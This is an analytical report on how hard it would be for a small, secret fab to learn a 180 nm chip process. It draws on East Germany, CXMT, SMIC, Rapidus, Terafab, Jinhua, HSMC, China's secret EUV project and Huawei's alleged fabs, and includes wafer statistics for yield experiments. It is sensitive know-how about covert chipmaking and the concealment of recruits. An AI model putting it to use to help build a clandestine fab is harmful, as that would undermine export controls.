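The people closest to the East German programme named several causes for its problems, and nobody has been able to determine precisely how much each contributed. In 1983 Heinz Wedler, the head of the chip combine in Erfurt, reported that yields and costs were not yet at the international level across the board. According to Buthmann, Wedler blamed the standard of the equipment, poor discipline in following the process and too little scientific understanding of it. Only the last of these is clearly a knowledge problem.

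Buthmann argues that the main causes of the failure were political, above all the leadership's military priorities and its obsession with security, rather than a lack of ability or willingness to work. By 1987 an informant was telling the Stasi that managers at Carl Zeiss Jena, the optics company that led the megabit project, had lost all motivation under its dictatorial director. Buthmann worked as a scientist in East Germany's high-technology sector in the 1980s, and the book is about the Stasi, so it was likely to stress these causes. But the construction delays in the 1960s and the 1983 report give some independent support to the view that much of the trouble came from something other than gaps in the engineers' knowledge.

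Bad management and missing knowledge are also hard to separate, because management kept people from learning. In 1967 the minister classified all of the Dresden institute's work. Its staff were to attend joint meetings with other plants but say nothing. The institute was supposed to hand its processes over to a factory in Frankfurt an der Oder. The factory's engineers had to visit Dresden to see how each process worked, but getting permission to enter the laboratories was slow and complicated. Augustine concludes that this isolation badly damaged the factory's work.

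Siemens and the American company AMD built successful fabs in Dresden after 1990, but they brought their own processes and experienced staff, so it is still unknown what the old East German workforce could have done with better machines alone. Park traces the region's success to the East German leadership's decision in 1986 to invest there, which suggests that the local workforce was capable and had mainly lacked good equipment and a sensible employer.

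The missing knowledge probably mattered most in taking the memory chips from sample to production, where small variations ruin yields and no stolen document could describe the plant's own machines. But poor equipment would also have hurt most at that stage, so the East German record is consistent with a large knowledge barrier for the memory chips without proving one.

### Is the literature enough for an old process?

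For a very simple process, public knowledge is nearly enough. Amateurs and university students have used it to make simple working circuits, and the Dresden team made chips with up to a few thousand transistors. But the smallest features on the Dresden chips of that period were between 6 and 20 micrometres wide, at least 30 times the length that gives the 180 nm node its name. A 180 nm process is old, as people who write about secret fabs tend to point out, but it is far from simple. Success with a calculator chip from the early 1970s is weak evidence that a team could learn a 180 nm process from books.

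The literature does contain at least one integrated process flow. Berkeley published its 350 nm process, which is only two generations older than 180 nm. A newcomer could learn from it the order of the steps, what each one has to achieve and where to measure, which would prevent many basic mistakes. However, the recipes suit Berkeley's machines and a laboratory that could tolerate results no factory would accept. A newcomer with different machines would have to work out most of the settings again, and a 180 nm process also needs some steps that the 350 nm process did not.

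There is no documented case of a team reaching a good yield at 180 nm from published sources alone. A well-equipped team of trained engineers could probably use the literature to get individual steps working and then make its first transistors. It would still have to do most of the work of improving yield, and part of that work would involve repeating mistakes that other companies made in the 1990s and never published.

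## How far have hired engineers taken new chipmakers?

Companies entering the chip industry have usually hired people who had already run a chipmaking process, or paid an established company to teach their staff, rather than trying to learn from documents alone. The results range from a memory maker that now sells worldwide to a factory in Wuhan that never made a chip.

### CXMT and the handwritten notes

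ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), founded in Hefei, China, in 2016, is the country's largest maker of DRAM. It gained some of its knowledge legally, from the technical documents of Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT said in 2019 that it had obtained more than ten million of these documents. It also gained knowledge from former Samsung employees, and South Korean prosecutors say that some of what they brought was stolen.

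Prosecutors allege that a Samsung engineer named Park copied out about 600 steps of Samsung's 18 nm DRAM process by hand and then joined CXMT. The notes allegedly included gas flow ratios, reactor pressures and photoresist settings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Samsung engineer accused of giving 10nm DRAM data to China's CXMT*. TechSpot reports that Park wrote them by hand because security systems could have flagged copied files or photographs of a screen, and that they filled 12 pages. That works out to about 50 steps per page, or roughly one line each, which is enough space for the order of the steps and their main settings, but not for the reasons behind them or for what to do when a step goes wrong.

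The courts have ruled on only part of this. The fullest account of the trials is 채 (2026), *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*, a Korean article that relays reporting by the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo. In April 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Jeon, a former Samsung manager, to seven years in prison for using Samsung's technology at CXMT while knowing that it was leaked. Jeon denied this throughout the trial but admitted it on appeal in September. An appeals court sentenced Kim, CXMT's first head of development, to six years, but the Supreme Court sent the case back in February 2026 because the lower court had not ruled separately on the acquisition, use and disclosure of the secrets. Park is a fugitive in China and has not stood trial. Most of the other defendants say they didn't know the information was stolen, and argue that the former Samsung engineers worked out the process by pooling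 their experience and memories.

Jeon's testimony is the best evidence of how useful the notes were. Jeon said CXMT's first attempt at a process flow for 18 nm was poor. After Park joined, the company quickly completed a 615-step flow and hardly changed the order of the steps afterwards. In 2018 it spent 1.5 trillion won, or more than $1 billion, ordering all the machines for a production line at once. Jeon told the court that no company would do this without a process it was sure would work. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT planned to use stolen Samsung IP to develop its DRAM* reports that Jeon also said CXMT had no research facilities when it was founded and never meant to develop the technology itself.

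Jeon worked on equipment spending, not on the process, so Jeon's belief that the process flow came from Samsung was partly inferred from the size of the order. Jeon was also appealing against a seven-year sentence and had reasons to tell the court what it had already concluded. But the confession went against the interests of Jeon's former employer and co-defendants, and it fits the photographs of Samsung's process flow that investigators found on a server in 2022.

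Even on the prosecutors' account, CXMT still had a great deal to do once it had the notes. A second development team, led by another former Samsung employee, took Samsung's designs apart and then tested and validated the technology, according to Chen and Hsiao in *Samsung ex-employees indicted for leaking DRAM tech to CXMT*. Engineers also had to adjust the recipes to CXMT's own machines and materials. Volume production of 18 nm chips began in 2023, seven years after Park allegedly wrote the notes. Samsung had developed the process in about five years, at a cost of 1.6 trillion won. So even with the notes and an experienced team, CXMT took longer than Samsung, though it also had to build a factory and hire a workforce in that time.

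CXMT probably needed less than seven years to learn to make chips. It announced a DRAM product at about 19 nm in September 2019, three years after its founding. The prosecutors' date is for a particular process, which the industry puts in the same "10-nanometre class" (10 to 19 nm) as the 2019 product.

CXMT doesn't publish its yields. They must be high enough to keep it in a market with three much larger competitors, although state support may cover some of the cost of defective chips. In 2024, about two years earlier than expected, it began volume production of HBM2, an older version of the stacked memory that AI processors use.

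If Jeon's account is right, several people with long careers at Samsung could not reconstruct a good process flow from memory until Park joined them with 12 pages of notes. The notes would have helped because a list of 600 steps with their settings is much easier to write down than to remember. But Park also brought a rare skill, having worked on the 18 nm process as a process architecture engineer, a job close to process integration. If the other defendants are right instead, experienced people rebuilt the flow without any notes. Neither account has outsiders making the chips from the notes alone.

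### SMIC and Liang Mong-song

The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has relied on hired engineers from the start. Its founder, Richard Chang, had run a Taiwanese chipmaker that TSMC bought in 2000. Chang moved to Shanghai that year, many Taiwanese engineers followed, and SMIC was processing wafers by late 2001. It also licensed technology, including a 180 nm process from Chartered, a chipmaker in Singapore. TSMC sued in 2003, alleging that SMIC had hired more than 100 TSMC employees and asked some of them to bring trade secrets. In 2005 SMIC agreed to pay $175 million, but the dispute resumed, and in 2009 a California jury found against SMIC.

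SMIC started very quickly, at nodes near those a modest secret fab might choose. But 180 nm was only about two years old at the time, and SMIC could openly buy new machines from suppliers who wanted its business.

SMIC's best-known recruit, Liang Mong-song, came much later. Liang had spent 17 years at TSMC before joining Samsung. TSMC accused Liang of passing on its secrets, and Taiwan's courts barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. By then Samsung had a 14 nm process in production, slightly ahead of TSMC's equivalent. SMIC hired Liang as joint chief executive in October 2017, when the company was struggling with 28 nm. SMIC began volume production at 14 nm about two years later.

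In December 2020 Liang wrote a resignation letter, which Chinese media published. In it he claimed that SMIC had developed five process generations, from 28 nm to 7 nm, in three years, and that most companies would have needed more than ten. Liang was arguing with the board at the time and had good reason to make his record look impressive. But his main claim held up in 2022, when the analysis company TechInsights took apart a bitcoin-mining machine and found a 7 nm chip that SMIC had made without EUV lithography.

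The case suggests that one person's judgement can greatly help a chipmaker that already has everything else. Liang had seen two companies through similar transitions, and could presumably tell SMIC's engineers which approaches to drop. SMIC had more than 2,000 of these engineers, by Liang's own count, and had been making chips for 16 years. It had also been working on 14 nm since at least 2015, with partners that included the Belgian research institute imec, so some of the progress would have come without Liang. A new fab that hired someone like Liang would have no such team of engineers to carry out the instructions.

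A chipmaker can also put a process into production without getting a good yield from it. The reported yields of Huawei's Ascend 910C are too uncertain to show how well SMIC's lines work.

### Rapidus

Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 by eight large firms including Toyota and Sony, is trying to start at the most advanced node. Japan's own chipmakers had stopped at about 40 nm, so Rapidus had to get the knowledge from abroad. It did so legally and with the owner's full cooperation, so the Rapidus case is a better test than CXMT's of what people can pass on.

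IBM made the first 2 nm test chip at its laboratory in Albany, New York, in 2021. IBM Research's *Leading the future of semiconductors in Japan* describes an agreement, signed in December 2022, for Rapidus engineers to join the laboratory's researchers and help turn the design into something a factory could produce. The first seven arrived in April 2023, and about 100 were there a year later. According to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung, Step Aside"... 100 Nippon Rapids Employees Dispatched to IBM Lab*, half worked on production processes and the rest on measuring devices or designing circuits. Together they were studying more than 300 topics. One priority was learning to use EUV machines, which are harder to handle than older lithography equipment. The engineers could also look for causes of low yield on the laboratory's experimental production line.

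Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* reports that more than 150 Rapidus engineers had trained in Albany by the end of 2024, and that about 80 later returned to the company's fab in Chitose, Hokkaido, to transfer the process and tune it. Rapidus had more than 1,000 permanent staff by December 2025. Money has not been a serious constraint so far. The Japanese government plans to provide about 2.9 trillion yen (about $18 billion), although Rapidus may need 5 trillion yen to reach stable production.

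The pilot line opened in April 2025, only about four months after ASML delivered the EUV machine in December 2024, and by July the first test wafers had transistors that behaved as expected. At that point, the training seemed to have worked.

Sixteen months later, Rapidus still could not make working SRAM, the fast memory located next to a processor's circuits. An advanced chip needs hundreds of millions of SRAM cells. 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026), citing unnamed people with knowledge of the project, reports that the company needed stable SRAM by summer 2026 to stay on schedule and is now at least several months behind.

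A standard SRAM cell has six transistors, which must be closely matched for the cell to hold its data. If a chip has 200 million cells and one in a million fails, it has 200 bad cells, which may be more than its spares can replace. To average only one bad cell per chip, the failure rate must be one in 200 million. A team can therefore demonstrate good individual transistors long before it can make a chip. The transistors in July 2025 were an achievement, but weak evidence about yield.

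The same report mentions persistent trouble with dust and particles in the cleanroom. Rapidus has presumably bought the best air filters and wafer carriers, so if it still has a particle problem, cleanliness depends on experience as well as equipment. *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) links the memory problem to the difficulty of using EUV to make the new transistors, whose gates surround the current. Using EUV was one of the main things the engineers had gone to Albany to learn.

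Rapidus has not published a yield, and it declined to discuss technical details when the reports appeared. It said it still aimed to begin mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027, between October 2027 and March 2028. In December it limited that target to standard chips and delayed high-performance chips for AI data centres to fiscal 2028 or later, according to Faisal (2026), in *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*, which relays a report by Nikkei Asia. Rapidus attributed the delay to more demanding customers, not to a late process.

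Official statements have been a poor guide to Rapidus's progress. In April 2026, Japan's economy ministry (METI) said in *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026) that the 2 nm research was going smoothly and according to the original plan. The company's chairman repeated in October that it was on schedule. The less flattering reports come from anonymous sources, who may also have motives, but the December delay makes them more believable.

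Part of the reason the training wasn't enough is probably that IBM did not have all the knowledge either. IBM gave up its chip factories in 2015, so nobody in Albany had ever made 2 nm chips in volume. The engineers seem to have learned well how to make good transistors on a research line, but IBM itself had yet to find out how to make the same thing hundreds of millions of times over.

Rapidus also changed a lot at once. Its fab has new machines and processes wafers one at a time instead of in batches, partly to give its AI models more data. TSMC's Arizona fab had a mature 4 nm process and engineers who knew it, and it matched Taiwan's yields in about six months. The difference in node explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

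### Terafab

In March 2026 Tesla and SpaceX, both run by Elon Musk, announced Terafab, a project to design, manufacture and package chips on one site in Austin, Texas. Musk has talked of starting at 100,000 wafers a month and eventually reaching a million. In a May filing, SpaceX put the first investment at $55 billion and the possible total at $119 billion.

The first step is a much smaller research fab, which will cost roughly $3 billion and process a few thousand wafers a month, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla to Spend $3 Billion on Chip Fab, Taps Intel for Support* (2026). Tesla has never run a fab. Intel joined the project in April, bringing its process technology and its knowledge of equipment and packaging. Musk has named Intel's future 14A process as the target.

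In June Tesla hired a factory manager who had spent almost 18 years at Intel. Electrek's *Tesla poaches 17-year Intel veteran to lead its 'Terafab' chip plant* (2026) calls this the first senior appointment to become public. The manager had most recently been responsible for moving Intel's 18A process from development into a factory, installing the tools and starting production. Tesla chose that experience well, because a shortage of people who could install machines delayed TSMC in Arizona. But Electrek also points out that Intel has thousands of such people and has still had serious trouble with its own advanced processes.

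At the time of the SpaceX filing, Terafab was in its "very early stages" and had no binding commitments, firm financial terms or final agreement on who would own the intellectual property. It has shown that a rich company can find experienced partners quickly, but it is too early to know whether those partners can get a newcomer's fab to work.

### Two projects that failed for other reasons

Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed memory company founded in 2016, paid UMC, a large Taiwanese contract chipmaker, to develop a DRAM process in Taiwan and transfer it to Jinhua's new factory, which was to cost more than $5 billion. UMC mostly made logic chips, so it hired engineers from the Taiwanese branch of Micron, the American memory maker. Some of them brought Micron's files. UMC pleaded guilty in an American court in 2020 to receiving a stolen trade secret and paid a $60 million fine. Jinhua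 denied wrongdoing, and a judge acquitted it in 2024.

By then the acquittal hardly mattered. In October 2018, while the factory was still preparing for production, the United States had barred American companies from supplying Jinhua without a licence. The ban was aimed at goods and technology, but it also removed the people who knew the machines, because the equipment makers called their engineers home. UMC suspended its work and the factory stalled, so UMC's team never had the chance to show whether it could reach a good yield there.

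Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC), founded in 2017, failed more simply. It announced an investment of about 128 billion yuan, then nearly $20 billion, in a fab for 14 nm and 7 nm chips. It hired Chiang Shang-yi, who had led research and development at TSMC, as chief executive. Nikkei Asia reported in 2020 that more than 50 other former TSMC employees had joined. HSMC obtained an advanced lithography machine from ASML, then pledged it to a bank as security for a loan.

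Its private backers never supplied the money they promised. Contractors went unpaid and construction stopped. The local government took over in late 2020 and dismissed the staff a few months later, before the company had produced any chips. Chiang had already left. He called the experience a nightmare and joined SMIC's board, which prompted Liang's letter of resignation.

HSMC brought in about as much outside experience as a newcomer could hope for, but its engineers had no finished building to work in, so they never used their knowledge there.

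### The newcomers compared

| Newcomer | Who brought the knowledge | People | Money | First working result | Volume production | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT | Former Samsung staff; Qimonda's files | At least ten from Samsung | 1.5 trillion won equipment order in 2018 | Product at about 19 nm in 2019 | 18 nm in 2023 | Unpublished |
| SMIC at 14 nm | Liang and existing staff | More than 2,000 engineers | An established company's budget | Not public | Late 2019 | Unpublished |
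| Rapidus | IBM | More than 150 trained; over 1,000 staff | About 2.9 trillion yen planned by the state | 2 nm transistors in July 2025 | Planned from late 2027 | Unpublished |
| Terafab | Intel; recruits | One senior recruit known by June 2026 | $3 billion for the research fab | None reported | No firm date | None |
| Fujian Jinhua | UMC; former Micron staff | Not public | More than $5 billion planned | None before the ban | Stalled in 2018 | None |
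| HSMC | Former TSMC staff | More than 50 from TSMC | 128 billion yuan promised, mostly not paid | None | Never | None |

The lack of yield figures is a serious gap. Companies announce their first transistor and first shipment, but most of the learning happens between those dates, and hardly anyone outside can see it. A company can also start "volume production" at a yield that loses money on every wafer. The dates in the table therefore show when a newcomer was willing to sell chips, which may be well before or well after its process was good.

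### Do people carry what paper cannot?

Both newcomers that reached volume production had people who had done similar work elsewhere, but so did HSMC and Jinhua, which did not reach it. No well-funded company of recent decades seems to have tried without such people, so the modern cases can't show whether they are essential or how far a team with modern machines but no experienced recruits would get. The closest comparison is still Dresden in the 1960s, where a team without experienced chipmakers managed to copy simple circuits.

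The historical evidence supports the same conclusion and has the same weakness. Goldberg and colleagues found no chip industry outside the United States that had developed without substantial foreign technology, and they judged that such transfers had been as important as state support. They use this to explain why China has struggled to reach the frontier with policies much like those of other Asian countries. Its subsidies were not unusual for the size of its market, but America's allies had easier access to foreign technology.

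This result challenges the idea that a country could build a fab in isolation. However, technology transfers combine documents, machines and people, so the result doesn't show how much the people alone contributed. It also concerns whole industries that had to sell chips at competitive prices. A single fab supplying only its own government would have a much easier task, and there is little historical evidence about such fabs.

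The cases give some idea of what people are needed for. At CXMT, written notes seem to have worked better than memory for the process flow. At SMIC, Liang probably contributed a sense of what to try first, which is the hardest kind of knowledge to write down. Rapidus's engineers had IBM's documents and experts but still had to discover for themselves why their memory cells failed, which suggests that both have limits.

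Experienced engineers know things that documents can't convey, but they are most useful when they also have a full written process flow, and a flow is most useful to people who have run one like it. CXMT had both, if the prosecutors are right, along with a billion dollars' worth of machines, and it still needed at least three years to announce a product.

### What the cases leave out

These newcomers are all large, and most of them aimed at or near the frontier with billions of dollars to spend. None is a small fab running an old process. They are also the projects that journalists and prosecutors noticed. A small fab that quietly gave up or reached a decent yield at 180 nm would not have made the news.

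The bias towards advanced nodes makes chipmaking look harder than it would be for a modest secret fab. Rapidus's trouble with 2 nm memory cells is poor evidence of how hard 180 nm is, because 180 nm transistors are much larger and many thousands of engineers have made them work. SMIC's first fab is a better guide. It had experienced staff, a licensed process and willing suppliers, and it took roughly a year to go from construction to its first wafers.

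The other differences put a secret fab at a disadvantage. CXMT, SMIC and Rapidus could divide the work among hundreds or thousands of engineers and call a supplier when a machine failed. Jinhua stopped after it lost its suppliers' help. A secret fab might have to start in the same position, with machines installed but nobody from the manufacturer to tune them.

Recruiting in secret may be easier than it sounds. 채 reports that some of CXMT's Korean staff were employed on paper by a fertiliser company, that others travelled to Hefei through other cities, and that executives referred to Samsung by a code name. China's secret project to build its own advanced lithography machines has reportedly recruited foreign-trained engineers as well. Investigators found the Samsung photographs only in 2022, six years after the alleged leak, while working on another case. But CXMT was hiding where its knowledge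 came from, not that it had a factory, and it could offer recruits a normal job at several times their old salary.

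## What do small size and secrecy add to the difficulty?

CXMT, SMIC and Rapidus could run thousands of wafers and call on hundreds of engineers or more. A small secret fab would have fewer wafers and fewer engineers, which would limit how much its staff could learn from their own production. Secrecy would also limit how much they could learn from anyone else.

### How many wafers does an experiment need?

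Suppose engineers change an etch recipe and want to know whether the yield has improved. They process one group of wafers with the old recipe and another with the new one, then compare the average yields. Yields differ from wafer to wafer even when nobody changes anything, so the new group may do better by luck. The number of wafers needed in each group is roughly

n = 2·(z₁ + z₂)²·σ²/δ²

σ is the standard deviation of yield between wafers, and δ is the improvement the engineers want to be able to detect. The other two numbers set how often they are willing to be wrong. By convention, z₁ is 1.96, which gives a 5 per cent chance of seeing a difference where none exists. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement of size δ, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. If σ is 10 percentage points and δ is 5, each group needs about 63 wafers, or 126 in total.

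Fabs commonly move wafers in lots of 25. Engineers who split a single lot in half to test a change would have less than a one-in-four chance of detecting that five-point improvement, so they would usually conclude that a useful change had done nothing.

Testing more dies on each wafer reduces the number of wafers needed, because part of the variation between wafers is chance, which shrinks as more dies are tested. If a wafer holds 40 large dies and on average half of them work, chance alone makes the result vary by about 8 percentage points. If real differences between wafers add another 6 points, the total is 10 (the square root of 8² + 6²). With 400 small dies, chance adds only 2.5 points and the total falls to 6.5. The experiment then needs 27 wafers per group. Testing even more dies could not reduce that below 23, because the real differences between wafers would remain. The saving is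 smaller if defects cluster, since neighbouring dies then tend to fail together.

| Improvement in yield | Wafers per group, σ = 10 points | Wafers per group, σ = 6.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | about 4 | about 2 |
| 10 points | about 16 | about 7 |
| 5 points | about 63 | about 27 |
| 2 points | about 390 | about 170 |
| 1 point | about 1,570 | about 660 |

(The formula slightly understates the smallest groups, because engineers with only a few wafers are also unsure how large σ is.)

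Test patterns can help even more, because engineers measure a quantity on them instead of just recording a pass or fail. If a change shifts the transistors' threshold voltage by twice its normal variation between wafers, a handful of wafers in each group will reveal it, even if the yield hardly moves. Engineers can also test several changes on the same wafers. Three changes make eight combinations, and if the fab processes 16 wafers with each combination, half of the 128 wafers will have any given change. The fab can therefore test all three changes with about as many wafers as it would need to test one. The results also give some indication of whether the changes affect one another, although measuring those interactions as precisely as the individual effects would take more wafers.

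With an eight-week learning cycle, a fab that processes 100 wafers a month has about 180 wafers to experiment on in each cycle, enough for one five-point comparison at σ = 10. A fab that processes 1,000 wafers a month could run 14 such comparisons at once. Both fabs wait eight weeks for each result, but the smaller one gets far fewer results in a year.

Small size matters least at the beginning. A newcomer's first faults are likely to be large, and a few wafers are enough to detect a 20-point improvement in yield. Small fabs fall behind later, when the remaining gains are a point or two each and only a big factory has enough wafers to detect them. An owner who needs only one working die in five may never have to look for gains that small.

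### What a small fab is spared, and what it lacks

A contract chipmaker runs many designs through the same factory, each with its own masks and weak points. A small fab with one product has to learn only one set of weak points. If it has only one machine of each kind, its engineers also don't have to make several machines behave alike, which gave the companies in Leachman's survey so much trouble.

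Having only one of each machine makes faults harder to trace. In a fab with five etching machines, engineers may notice that all the bad wafers went through the third. With a single machine, good and bad wafers all go through it, so engineers can't compare machines and have to rely on timing instead, for instance by checking whether the trouble began after maintenance.

Breakdowns also do more damage in a small fab. Suppose it has 40 machines, one of each kind, and each is out of service 5 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, at least one will be down 87 per cent of the time. Wafers can wait for a repair, but a long wait between steps can ruin them, and it also lengthens the learning cycle. The length of the wait depends heavily on who repairs the machine.

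### The people a secret fab cannot ask

According to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*, ASML's machines are of little use without help from the company's engineers. The problem is probably smaller for old machines, which many technicians outside the manufacturer have repaired. But losing the manufacturer's help hurts a newcomer more than an established fab, whose own staff have watched the supplier's engineers work for years.

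Secrecy would also make exchange with other chipmakers one-sided. Engineers in a secret fab can read papers and listen to talks, but they can't describe a puzzling fault to a former colleague or ask whether another fab has seen it. Such a conversation would have been the quickest fix for the groups whose laser wire was too long.

A secret fab that rarely hires also has to rely on what its first recruits knew. This is a bigger handicap near the frontier, where knowledge goes out of date, than at 180 nm, where the important discoveries are more than twenty years old.

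Secrecy inside a project can do as much harm as secrecy towards the outside world. Process integration depends on people who know what happens several steps before and after their own, and strict need-to-know rules keep them from learning this. The Dresden institute lost much of the value of its stolen documents this way. Los Alamos was also secret, but its scientists discussed the whole project at weekly meetings, despite the army's misgivings. A small group has an advantage here, since thirty people in one building can all know what everyone else is doing.

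### China's secret lithography machine

The best recent evidence on secrecy and learning concerns a chipmaking machine rather than a fab. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that former ASML engineers working on a government project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV lithography machine in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. The account relies mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project.

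The Chinese prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and its machines began producing commercial chips nearly two decades later. The Chinese team would have taken about five years if it met the 2030 date. As the analyst Jeff Koch told Reuters, China has the advantage that commercial EUV machines already exist.

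The project's sources said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. A recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered experts signing bonuses starting at $420,000 to $700,000. Inside the laboratory the veterans worked under false names, and one of them recognised former colleagues who were doing the same. Despite this secrecy, the project had brought together several people from one company, who could build on their shared experience.

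About 100 recent graduates were taking apart components of EUV machines and of older lithography machines that use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). A camera filmed each desk to document the work, and anyone who reassembled a component received a bonus. This is an unusually direct attempt to capture practical skill. Film can record the order in which someone removed the parts, which a written report might omit, but not how tight a screw felt or why the graduate hesitated.

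Much of the remaining difficulty was in the optics. ASML gets its mirrors from the German company Zeiss, which takes months to make them, and the Chinese team had struggled to obtain anything comparable. The team tried and failed to build a machine as small as ASML's, which is about the size of a school bus, so it built a prototype many times larger. The team's knowledge of ASML's machine did not include how to make the mirrors, because people at Zeiss held that skill.

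Secrecy also kept teams apart in the wider effort, in which Huawei coordinated thousands of engineers across companies and research institutes. One source said Huawei's teams "don't know what the other teams work on". Reuters gives no example of this causing a delay, so its effect on progress is unknown.

Later news has not changed the main result. In July 2026, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin, 2026) described the EUV machine as still years from production. A week later, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported that it had made no chips. In September, Huawei's Richard Yu told journalists that China was developing EUV machines but still relied on DUV, according to *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026).

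In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled an EUV light source that it said was 90 per cent Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that it produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. Commercial machines use 250 watts or more. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. They also suspected that the announcement was partly meant to attract funding and put pressure on Washington. Their forecast can be right even if the Shenzhen team meets its target, because making a few working chips with a prototype is much easier than building a machine that a factory can rely on.

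China has made more progress with DUV. Potkin reports that a state-owned company, Aishengna, has begun producing immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the wafer. It reportedly plans about five this year and 20 in 2027. The machines still need testing, and analysts at JP Morgan Chase pointed out that high-volume manufacturing depends on "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs". (Overlay is how accurately each layer lines up with the one below.) A toolmaker needs working fabs to gather that evidence. Even for this much more open effort, an analyst quoted in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) thinks a prototype achieves nothing without thousands of suppliers and customers acting together.

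### The alleged Huawei fabs

In August 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, warned that Huawei was building secret fabs across China to get around US sanctions. Huawei had allegedly acquired at least two existing plants and was building three more, with an estimated $30 billion from the state, according to Business Recorder's *Huawei is building secret network for chips, trade group warns* (2023). The five included Fujian Jinhua's stalled memory factory and the Shenzhen company Pengxinxu's plant for 28 and 40 nm logic chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions*.

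Later reporting has supported much of the story about the physical plants. In May 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of three new plants in the Guanlan area of Shenzhen, which had been under construction since 2022. According to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, the newspaper's sources said that Huawei ran one plant, and that the toolmaker SiCarrier and the memory company SwaySure ran the other two.

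Huawei's control of the plants is harder to establish. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) imposed export restrictions on Pengxinxu, SwaySure, SiCarrier and another chipmaker, SiEn, because they posed a "significant risk" of contributing to Huawei's efforts. That finding doesn't establish who owns or runs the companies. The House Select Committee on the CCP's 2025 investigation, *Selling the Forges of the Future*, went further and said that Huawei directs a "clandestine network" of fabs and toolmakers, but the committee was arguing for tighter export controls.

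TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025) reports that it is unclear who owns three fabs meant to supply Huawei, and that Huawei denied planning a fab of its own. According to TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust*, the alleged network had grown to 11 fabs by July 2026, and Huawei still denied that the network existed.

The committee's most useful finding for the question of learning is that SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn were each among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five leading equipment makers between 2022 and 2024. The equipment makers provided this information themselves, so it is more reliable than the claims about Huawei's role. The fabs therefore bought new machines as ordinary customers for most of that time, before the United States restricted them in December 2024. ASML also applied for US licences to send items to SwaySure,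 SiEn and its own repair subsidiaries in China. None of the applications the committee reviewed had been approved, but most of ASML's exports from the Netherlands did not need US approval.

If the allegation is true, Huawei hid its connection to the fabs, much as CXMT allegedly used other companies to hide where its engineers came from. The fabs themselves were large, visible and in contact with suppliers, so they are poor evidence of how well a fab's engineers can learn when secrecy cuts them off from suppliers. None of the fabs has published a yield, either.

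Outsiders disagree about how many AI chips Huawei gets. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites estimates for 2025 that range from the US government's figure of at most 200,000 to 800,000. The higher figure depends on a stockpile of memory, so neither number is much evidence of how well any particular fab works.

### What a small group could expect

A small group that already had older machines and wanted a 180 nm process would face a much easier task than the thousands of people with state backing in Shenzhen, who have not yet made chips with an EUV machine. EUV lithography is among the hardest technologies in the industry, so their lack of chips so far doesn't show that a small group could not make any. The Shenzhen dates are also almost no help in estimating how long a 180 nm process would take.

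The Shenzhen project's dependence on experienced people is more relevant. A small group might be able to afford to hire them, since thirty signing bonuses at the rates China offered would cost between $13 million and $21 million. But China could also offer recruits official protection, further work at state institutes and, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, passports for some who had become citizens of other countries. A private group could offer little beyond money, and a small state might have few experts abroad who wanted to return.

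A large state can also offset some of the disadvantages of secrecy. A national optics institute in Changchun helped the Shenzhen team fit the light source to the optics, and Huawei can persuade fabs to test Chinese toolmakers' machines. A small group without such partners would have to solve more of its problems using its own, smaller supply of wafers.

A small fab would also have little cover for absences, because it might have only one person who understands each part of the process, while a large chipmaker has several. If the small fab's only integration engineer left, the remaining staff would still have every recipe but might not know which settings they could safely change when the next fault appeared.

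## What can AI already do for engineers who develop chip processes?

Two kinds of AI matter for this work. Optimisation algorithms search for good machine settings by comparing the results of earlier experiments. Language models, trained on large amounts of text, can answer questions, write recipes and summarise records. They might take over or speed up three jobs that experienced process engineers do: recalling what the industry knows, planning experiments, and diagnosing faults from the fab's own data.

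### An etching game

In the best-known experiment, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at Lam Research, a leading maker of etching machines, turned recipe development into a game to compare people with algorithms. The experiment, published in *Nature* in March 2023 as *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, did not involve language models.

Players had to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide. Each recipe had 11 settings, such as pressure, electrical power, gas flows and wafer temperature. A simulator that Lam had calibrated with real data then produced a picture of the hole and six measurements, including its width at the top and at its widest point. The player won when all six were within the limits. The game charged $1,000 for each recipe, to cover the wafer and the measurements, and another $1,000 for each batch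 of recipes. Both charges are close to the real costs. About one in 33,000 random recipes would have met the target.

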